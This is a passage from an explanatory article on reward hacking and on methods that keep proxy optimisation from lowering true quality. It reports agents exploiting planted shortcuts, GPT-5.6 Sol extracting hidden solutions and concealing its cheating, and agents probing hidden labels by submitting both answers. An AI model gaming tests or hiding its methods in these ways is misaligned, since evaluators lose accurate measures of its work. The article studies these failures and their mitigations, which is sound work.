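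A gap can also appear when the agent has never seen the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different collection of tests from SpecBench's. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of this 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The development tests contained only valid programs, so they gave the agent no feedback on error handling.

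Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference version, but length explained only about a fifth of the variance. Test density may also have contributed. Tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, while those with more than 25,000 lines average 54 tests for 45,600. The larger programs have about a ninth as many tests per line, so the effects of size and sparse testing are hard to separate.

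Zhao and colleagues all work at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, so they have an interest in how the strategies compare. But their results don't consistently favour AIDE, and their most striking failure comes from an AIDE run. A more important limitation is that the hidden tests are also finite, so passing them doesn't prove that a program meets its specification.

### Shortcuts that beat honest solutions

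In SpecBench, a correct program can get a perfect visible score, so an ideal search would have no reason to cheat. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, study a harder situation, in which a shortcut scores better than any honest solution. They built three prediction tasks from artificial data and planted a shortcut in each:

- **Repeated sources.** The data come from many sources, such as devices, with four training rows and one visible test row for each. An honest model can predict the part of the target that depends on the measured features, but each source also has its own offset. An agent can capture the offset by averaging that source's training rows. The hidden test uses new sources, for which there are no rows to average.
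- **Near-duplicates.** Each visible test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target value, so an agent can copy the answer. The hidden test has no such copies.
- **No signal.** The labels are coin flips. Any accuracy reliably above 50% on the visible test comes from fitting those particular labels.

In the first task, the features explain 40% of the target's variance, the offsets another 40%, and noise the remaining 20%. Even a perfect honest model leaves 60% of the variance unexplained. Averaging a source's four training rows leaves only about 25% unexplained, with 20% from noise in the test row and 5% from noise in the average.

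Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents about 180 times each, with instructions modelled on Autoresearch: edit a solution, score it on the visible test, keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise undo it. Two language models then judged the final solutions, using evidence that included their scores on the hidden test. On average, they classed 57.1% of the solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for repeated sources, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the task with no signal. Half the runs also included a warning not to rely on leaked or duplicated data, which reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

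Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, but more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. So the pattern in SpecBench, where more capable models had smaller gaps, doesn't hold here. A more capable agent is better at building a program that passes every test honestly, but it may also be better at finding a shortcut. Once it finds a shortcut that scores higher than any honest solution can, the rule of keeping the best score prevents it from going back to an honest one.

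Prasad and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of a larger budget. They did compare runs with the same model, task, amount of data and prompt. When one such run involved reward hacking and another didn't, the one with reward hacking had kept more changes about 76% of the time (counting ties as half). But the hacking could have caused the extra changes, since finding a shortcut makes further improvements in the score possible.

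The judges were told to count solutions that came from ordinary optimization of a bad score, so the 57.1% figure is also not a rate of deliberate cheating. Averaging by source is sensible if the same sources will appear again, and the standard instructions asked only for the lowest error. The sample experiment log in those instructions even included an attempt to predict from group averages, though it was marked as discarded.

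The agents' notes provide some evidence that they were aware of the reward hacking. In 59.3% of the runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, the agent either identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. The agent explicitly doubted the method's validity in only 16.6%.

Keeping the best score doesn't always lead to cheating. In preliminary runs of the original Autoresearch program, which has agents improve the training of a small language model, Prasad and colleagues found no clear cases of cheating, even when they added pressure and set unattainable targets. They suspect that the program's strict experimental procedure and detailed instructions helped. The trials were small, and the agents also had many legitimate changes to try.

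### Selecting agents on hidden scores

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a longer search was followed by less reward hacking. The system, AIDE², searches for a better research agent by rewriting the code that manages a language model's work, without changing the model. It runs each new agent on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget and keeps the rewrite if the agent's average grade improves. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

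Srikanth and colleagues then tested agents from different points in this search on speeding up GPU kernels, a type of task they hadn't used for selection. They measured 38 combinations of a kernel and a model that uses it. They counted a combination as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster on its own but, in training, either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup.

| Agent | Reward hacking rate |
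|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Best agent at step 47 | 39% |
| Best agent at step 85 | 32% |
| Agent developed by Weco AI's staff | 39% |

AIDE² differs from SpecBench in the score it uses for selection. Each agent sees only a visible score while working on a task, but AIDE² uses hidden data to grade the solution the agent returns. An agent that overfits the visible score therefore tends to get a poor grade. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the visible score, so a search that selected on that score would have preferred them.

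The extra compute also went into finding a better agent, not into longer work on each kernel, which was limited to 20 steps for every agent. In the earlier kernel study, the gap widened between steps 10 and 100, and the new study doesn't test whether the improved agent would avoid that. The new study's results are compatible with SpecBench's if better agents hack less at a given budget but searching longer with the same agent still widens the gap.

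The cause of the decline is unclear because Srikanth and colleagues didn't test the final agent's changes separately. The agent adds a reminder to every request for code that hidden data will determine its score. All the agents in this test used Gemini 3 Flash, and a similar warning reduced that model's hacking rate by only 5 points in BaitBench, a reduction that could be due to chance. The final agent also has a rule for avoiding solutions with lucky scores, but the rule never changed which solution the agent selected. A new search policy may matter more. The starting agent always worked on its best-scoring solution, while the final one divides its effort among five approaches, using a rule similar to UCT's.

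The size of the decline is uncertain too. The drop from 55% to 32% is a change from 21 combinations to 12, and the figures come from a single line of agents. Srikanth and colleagues also work at Weco AI.

The hidden grade is itself a proxy, since AIDE² receives it after every rewrite and uses it to choose which agent to keep. Because of this selection, the incumbent's grade could not fall, and it rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The final agent also outperformed the starting agent on all four of the other benchmarks, which were not used for selection. It scored slightly below the step-47 agent on two of them, but within the margin of error. There is therefore little sign that the search had begun to exploit the grade.

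Hidden scores offer less protection if agents can query them repeatedly. Akhbari describes agents that submitted both possible labels for a hidden example and compared the scores to learn which label was correct. In AIDE², the component that rewrites the agents can examine the files each evaluation produces as well as the average grade, and one of its rewrites worked around a crash in a task's hidden scoring script. But each new grade requires a full evaluation of an agent, which limits how often the component can probe the hidden data.

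### Strict checking at a fixed budget

A proof checker removes most of the difference between a high score and a correct answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses one to test AI systems on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

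Each system gets one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). The maximum budget is $20,400 per system, so if GPT-6 Astra spent all of it, each solved problem cost about $10,200.

Most of that compute produced no accepted proof, but the user can see that. In SpecBench, by contrast, agents that failed many of the hidden tests still scored nearly perfectly on the visible ones.

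Results at a single budget don't show how quickly performance improves with spending. Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the benchmark, also lists solutions from outside its official runs. The list covers 17 of the 68 problems, but it includes every solution, whether or not AI was involved, so the difference between two and 17 doesn't measure the return on a larger budget.

### When cheating makes the score unusable

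METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered cheating when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. Its rate of cheating was the highest recorded for any publicly tested model.

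The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

How cheating is scored can greatly change a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those attempts are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first two methods and within it under the third.

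None of the three methods recovers the model's true ability. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success treats the proxy as true quality. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

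Even comparisons with other models depend on how cheating is counted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard method. If cheating counts as success, its estimate is more than twenty times as high. Anyone who plotted such a model's score against its budget would have to inspect the runs to tell whether a larger budget had let the model solve more tasks or cheat on more of them.

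## Methods for keeping true quality from falling

In best-of-*n*, the number of samples sets both the compute and the strength of selection, so drawing more samples also leads to choosing outputs with higher scores, where the score may be wrong. Some methods keep this link and stop the search early. Others set the two separately, so a user can use more compute without selecting more strongly.

To compare these methods, suppose again that quality equals the score quantile up to 0.95 and that the top-scoring 5% of answers are worthless. A random answer then has an expected quality of 0.45. Best-of-*n* peaks at 0.62 with four samples and falls towards zero as *n* grows.

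### Finding the hacking threshold

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose for choosing *n*, estimates where this peak is. It works as follows:

1. Collect a set of the model's answers, with a proxy score and a measure of true quality for each.
2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile *u*.
3. Use the labelled answers to estimate the slope of expected quality, ∫₀¹ *m*(*u*)(1 + *n* ln *u*)*u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*, where *m*(*u*) is the average quality at quantile *u*.
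4. Find the *n* at which the slope is zero, and round it to a whole number.

In the example, the slope is zero at *n* = 3.94, so HedgeTune returns 4.

Getting the true-quality labels takes the most resources. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge, or a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every candidate. The user needs the labels only once, for calibration. But if they come from a judge, HedgeTune finds the setting that maximizes the judge's ratings, which may not maximize true quality.

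The labels also have to include the highest-scoring answers, which are rare. If only the top 0.1% of answers were worthless, a random set of 500 labelled answers would contain none of them 61% of the time, and the calibration would show no reason to stop. A single *n* calibrated over many requests can also be too large for some and too small for others.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the "true" scores, and they trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, in some cases with noise in a quarter of the labels. When the true score rose and then fell as *n* increased, they could find the *n* at the peak. They add that a team with only preference data can still look for a good setting by trial and error.

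### Early stopping in reinforcement learning

The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where training takes the place of sampling. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often it occurs in small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at different distances from it. They optimized each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below its peak. Because the rewards were random and the worlds were simple, this rate can't show how often the drop happens in real training.

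Their explanation is geometric. A policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Its expected reward is a linear function of those frequencies, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a face, then along that face.

Suppose training moves along an edge at 60° to the proxy's direction. If both rewards have length 1, each unit of movement adds 0.5 to the proxy reward. If the true reward's direction is 20° from the proxy's, it is at most 80° from the edge, so the true reward still rises. If it is 40° from the proxy's, its angle to the edge can be as much as 100°, in which case each unit of movement reduces the true reward by 0.17.

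This suggests stopping training when the angle between its path and the proxy reaches 90° − θ, where θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and true rewards. Below that threshold, training cannot lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that their early-stopping method avoids the drop in true reward and derive limits on how much reward it gives up.

The user has to supply θ, which can't be calculated from the proxy alone. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. A large θ stops training early, even when the true reward would have kept rising, and at 90° or more training can't safely start. The guarantee also assumes that training follows steepest ascent, which practical training only approximates.

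### Soft best-of-n

Early stopping leaves compute unused. Soft best-of-*n* can use more of it because it has a second setting, a sharpness γ. It draws *n* candidates and returns candidate *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, with probability

exp(γ*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γ*s*ⱼ).

At γ = 0 the method chooses at random, and as γ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. Khalaf and colleagues show that at the best γ, the score and true quality have zero covariance among the answers the method returns. Below that value, raising γ still improves the average true quality of those answers.

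A fixed γ limits the damage from a larger *n*. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no candidate has more than exp(γ) times the weight of another, so no answer becomes more than exp(γ) times as probable as it was under the original model, for any *n*. In the example with the worthless top 5%, quality with unlimited candidates is 0.59 at the best setting, γ ≈ 4.5. This is slightly below the peak of best-of-*n*, but it doesn't collapse as *n* grows.

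Khalaf and colleagues also tested a case where the proxy was exact except among its top 5% of answers, which it ranked in the wrong order. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-*n* with a tuned γ had an expected true reward about 10% higher than best-of-*n*. Tuning γ again requires true-quality labels.

With unlimited candidates, soft best-of-*n* gives the distribution that maximises the average score minus 1/γ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson approximates this distribution with a single parameter, μ. It adds 1 to a Poisson variable with mean μ, draws that many candidates, and returns the candidate with the highest score. If scores are uniformly distributed, its divergence is within 0.007 of the optimal distribution's at the same average score. But μ sets both the compute and the strength of selection, so a user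 who raises it to use more compute can still pass the hacking threshold.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might choose, and picks at random from the top fraction *q* by score, ignoring differences in score within that fraction. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper summarised in *New paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015). The expected harm is at most 10 times the base distribution's when *q* = 0.1, and at most 100 times when *q* = 0.01.

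The proof is short. Picking from the top fraction *q* makes an action at most 1/*q* times as probable as it was under the base distribution. So for any cost *c* that is never negative,

E[*c* under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/*q*) · E[*c* under the base distribution].

The cost function can be anything, including harms that nobody thought to measure.

Best-of-*n* has the same bound with *n* in place of 1/*q*, since it makes an action at most *n* times as probable. Suppose one trade in 10,000 from a base distribution loses £1 million and the others lose nothing, so the expected cost is £100. The table assumes that the losing trades have the highest scores.

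| Selection rule | Limit on expected cost | Actual expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One trade from the base distribution | £100 | £100 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Best of 10 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Best of 1,000 | £100,000 | £95,000 |
| Best of 100,000 | £10 million | £1 million |

A program can approximate the quantilizer by drawing *N* candidates and choosing one at random from the top *qN*, rounded up. Its limit stays at £1,000 for every *N*, whereas the protection that best-of-*n* provides weakens with each extra sample.

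For the same cost limit, the quantilizer also gets a higher score. With *q* = 0.1, its average score quantile is 0.95, while best-of-10 averages 0.91. Best-of-*n* needs 19 samples to average 0.95, which raises its cost limit to 19 times the base cost. MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same kind of cost limit. In the example with the worthless top 5%, the best *q* is about 0.3, which gives a quality of 0.69. One in six of the answers it picks from is worthless, but the rest are good enough to outweigh them.

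How safe and useful a quantilizer is depends on its base distribution. If ordinary actions are dangerous, ten times their expected harm may be unacceptable, and if they are never useful, the top tenth won't be much better. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the increases in risk multiply. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses each one separately, the disaster can become 10¹⁰ times as probable. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but requires a base distribution over plans.

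### Pessimism about rare answers

Huang and colleagues call their version of pessimistic sampling InferenceTimePessimism. It has one setting for the number of samples, *N*, and another for caution, β. With scores from 0 to 1, it works as follows:

1. It draws *N* answers and scores them.
2. It gives an answer with score *s* the weight *w* = max(0, (*s* − λ)/β), choosing the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
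3. It draws *N* fresh answers, accepts each with probability *w*/*M*, where *M* = (1 − λ)/β, and returns the first one it accepts.
4. If it accepts none, it returns one more fresh answer.

Suppose the first four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. The cutoff is then 0.5, and the answers get weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. The method accepts a fresh answer that scores 0.6 with probability 0.2, and one that scores 0.8 with probability 0.6. Halving β to 0.05 raises the cutoff to 0.6, so the method can accept only answers that score above 0.6.

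With enough samples, this procedure approximates the distribution that maximises the average score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is half the amount by which the distribution's own coverage coefficient exceeds one, so it is large when the distribution gives high probability to answers that the original model rarely gives. High scores are most likely to be wrong on these answers, because the reward model has had little training on them.

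This penalty gives stronger protection than the one behind soft best-of-*n*. Under pessimism, no answer becomes more than about 1 + 1/β times as probable as under the original model, which is a factor of 11 at β = 0.1. With the same penalty weight, soft best-of-*n* has γ = 10 and a limit of exp(10), or about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that once *N* is at least some constant times (1/β) · log(1/(βε)), the shortfall against a comparison policy with coverage coefficient *C* is at most a constant times

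√(*C*ε²) + β*C* + ε²/β,

where ε² is again the reward model's average squared error. The table sets the constant to 1, with *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01 as before.

| β | Loss from caution (β*C*) | Loss from scoring errors (ε²/β) | Limit on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.37 |
| 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.09 |
| 0.03 | 0.300 | 0.003 | 0.33 |

The best β is ε/√*C*, which a user rarely knows. A poor choice weakens the guarantee, but increasing *N* doesn't weaken it further. At β = 0.003 the method needs about 3,500 samples, again ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of 1/ε samples to reach the best possible guarantee.

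The method is called scaling-monotonic, but its true quality can still fall as the number of samples, *N*, grows. The theorem guarantees only a minimum quality. If that minimum is 0.70 and the method starts at 0.80, more samples could lower its quality to 0.71, but not below 0.70.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With a small reward model called OASST, the accuracy of best-of-*n* rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while that of pessimism kept rising. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to single answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, at up to 8,192 samples. The reported margins are around one point.

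| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-*n* | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. The comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β each time but always ran best-of-*n* with all 8,192 samples. With the OASST reward model, best-of-*n* with a tuned *n* would have done at least as well as a single answer. Pessimism's practical advantage is therefore that a user can increase the number of samples without retuning the method.

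### Whether tuned best-of-n is already optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the case for replacing best-of-*n*. Block also worked on the pessimism paper. Their analysis redefines quality as a win rate, the probability that the returned answer is better than a fresh one from the original model. It redefines the reward model's error as the probability that it ranks a random pair of answers wrongly, with partial penalties for ties.

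Sriraman and Block argue that this fits practice better, because developers usually train reward models on pairwise comparisons, and best-of-*n* uses only the ranking. Doubling every score changes the average squared error but not the answer that best-of-*n* returns.

Under these definitions, best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block conclude that the weakness Huang and colleagues found is "an artifact of the assumptions". In the earlier proof, best-of-*n* does badly because of rare answers with large errors, and these hardly affect a win rate. Sriraman and Block also construct cases where pessimism's shortfall in win rate is arbitrarily many times that of a simpler rule.

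That simpler rule draws *N* answers and picks at random from the top 1/*M*, so it is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M*. Its shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

*E*_M + *M* · ε_pw + 1/*N*,

where ε_pw is the pairwise error and *E*_M is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds *M* times the original model's. If the comparison policy picks from the model's best 1% of answers, *E*_M is zero at *M* = 100. With a pairwise error of 0.001, the limit then falls towards 0.1 as *N* grows, ignoring the constant. For best-of-*n*, the error term grows in proportion to *N*, so Sriraman and Block agree that too many samples can still lead to reward hacking. Their rule avoids this, but the user has to choose *M*.

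The two papers are consistent because they prove different things. A method that returns a slightly better answer 99.9% of the time has a win rate of 99.9%, however bad its other answers are. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of expected quality. Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chatbot whose answers people compare side by side. For a program that moves money, the size of the rare losses matters, so the earlier analysis is more relevant. Sriraman and Block ran no experiments, so their optimality result doesn't show how their rule performs with real reward models.

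### Best-of-Majority

If an answer is common, a reward model with a small average error can't be very wrong about it. An answer that makes up a share *p* of the generating model's output contributes *p* times its squared error to the average squared error, ε², so its error is at most ε/√*p*. With ε = 0.01, the error is at most about 0.03 for an answer the generating model gives 10% of the time, but could be as large as 1 for an answer it gives once in 10,000 samples.

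Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, use this to combine voting with a reward model. Their method draws *N* answers, discards any whose share of the sample is below a threshold α, and submits the *k* highest-scoring answers that remain. The result counts as the best of the *k*. They prove that the shortfall is at most

ε_opt + O(√(*C*ε²/*k*)) + O(*C* · exp(−*N*/(32*C*))),

where ε_opt is the scoring error on the best answer. Only the last term depends on *N*, and it shrinks as *N* grows. No method can have a better worst-case guarantee, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

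The proof assumes exactly one best answer and sets the threshold α to 3/(4*C*), where 1/*C* is the probability that the model gives that answer. If the model is right 10% of the time, α is 7.5%. A user who overestimates how often the model is right could set the threshold above the right answer's share, and drawing more samples would then make the method more likely to discard that answer. The method also needs answers that repeat. Maths problems have short final answers that a program can group, but two essays are almost never identical, so with a large sample every essay would fall below the threshold.

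Di and colleagues also formally define "scaling-monotonic". For a fixed request, *k* and *C*, a method is scaling-monotonic if, for every δ > 0, there are an error level ε₀ and a sample size *N*₀ such that the shortfall is below δ whenever *N* ≥ *N*₀ and the average error is at most ε₀. Best-of-Majority meets this definition, but best-of-*n* and majority voting don't. With best-of-*n*, for any positive ε₀ there are reward models that make a large enough *N* harmful. With majority voting, a wrong answer can be the most common one.

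They write that the property guarantees that performance won't degrade as *N* grows, but the definition doesn't ensure this, because a method whose shortfall alternated between zero and ε as *N* increased would satisfy it.

The definition also differs from Huang and colleagues' use of the term. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, with qualities of 1 and 0.9, and the scores are exact. With β = 0.1 and unlimited samples, pessimism returns the better answer 75% of the time, so its average shortfall stays at 0.025. Pessimism has the floor that Huang and colleagues prove, but with a fixed β it can't bring the shortfall below every δ.

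In Di and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered the problems and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored them. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of best-of-*n* tended to fall as *N* rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady and did best from 200 samples on. With 500 samples on MATH-500 and one submitted answer, the results were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
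|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | 83.6% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.003 | 86.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.015 | 87.4% |
| Majority voting | 86.4% |

At α = 0.003, the method discards only answers that appear once in 500 samples, and this alone recovers most of the difference between best-of-*n* and majority voting. At the best threshold tested, the method beats majority voting by at most one point, or five problems.

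### Refreshing the score

All these methods take the score as given. Another approach corrects it by labelling the answers the search selects and retraining the reward model on them. In the example with the worthless top 5%, 100 random answers would include about five worthless ones, while almost all the winners of best-of-100 would be worthless. Labelling the winners therefore reveals this kind of error much faster. Aouad and colleagues' finding that adding comparisons improves results slowly may not apply here, since they didn't aim the extra comparisons at the search's winners.

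Each correction raises the hacking threshold but may not remove it. Suppose retraining reduces the worthless share from the top 5% to the top 0.1%. Best-of-*n* then peaks at 31 samples instead of four, with an expected quality of 0.94 instead of 0.62. The remaining flaw is 50 times rarer, but the best *n* is only about eight times as large. Drawing 10,000 samples would still return a worthless answer almost every time.

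For coding agents, the equivalent is to write new hidden tests like those in SpecBench. Hidden tests give an unbiased estimate of a program's pass rate when the developers chose the program without looking at the results. If they use the results to choose between programs, the optimizer's curse makes the estimate too high. If 100 programs would each pass half of all possible tests and their results are independent, the highest scorer on 100 hidden tests will pass about 62 or 63 on average, but only about 50 of 100 new tests.

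Repeated use causes more damage when the agent sees the results, because it can then adapt its code to the hidden tests. Keeping some tests for a single final check avoids both problems, but the developers have to replace those tests if they continue the search after seeing the result. Fresh tests also help only if they can catch errors that the old ones miss. A developer who misunderstood the specification when writing the old tests will probably repeat the mistake in the new ones.

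### A score that is wrong everywhere

If the score is 0.3 too high for every answer, none of the selection rules changes its choice, because each depends only on the order of the scores or the differences between them. The pairwise error is zero, but Huang and colleagues' error measure is still 0.3, so their guarantee is weak even though the ranking is perfect.

A score that ranks every answer backwards is much worse. The table gives each rule's expected quality when the user has tuned it for the example with the worthless top 5%, and then for a score where quality is 1 minus the quantile. The last three rules have unlimited candidates.

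| Selection rule | Top 5% worthless | Ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Best of 4 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Soft best-of-*n*, γ = 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Pessimism, β = 0.125 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

When the ranking is reversed, every rule does worse than a random answer, and the quantilizer, which did best in the first case, does worst. Its limit on harm still holds, but that limit does not guarantee an improvement on the base distribution. Best-of-Majority would choose the worst of the common answers. Early stopping in reinforcement learning would help only if the user already knew that the angle between the proxy and true rewards could be 90° or more.

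Khalaf and colleagues point out that the best policy in this case is the original model with no selection at all. Finding that out takes only a little information about true quality. If people compare five random pairs of answers and disagree with the score every time, there is only a 3% chance that an uninformative score would produce that result. By contrast, to have a 95% chance of finding even one example of a flaw in the top 0.1% of answers, people would need to label about 3,000 random answers.
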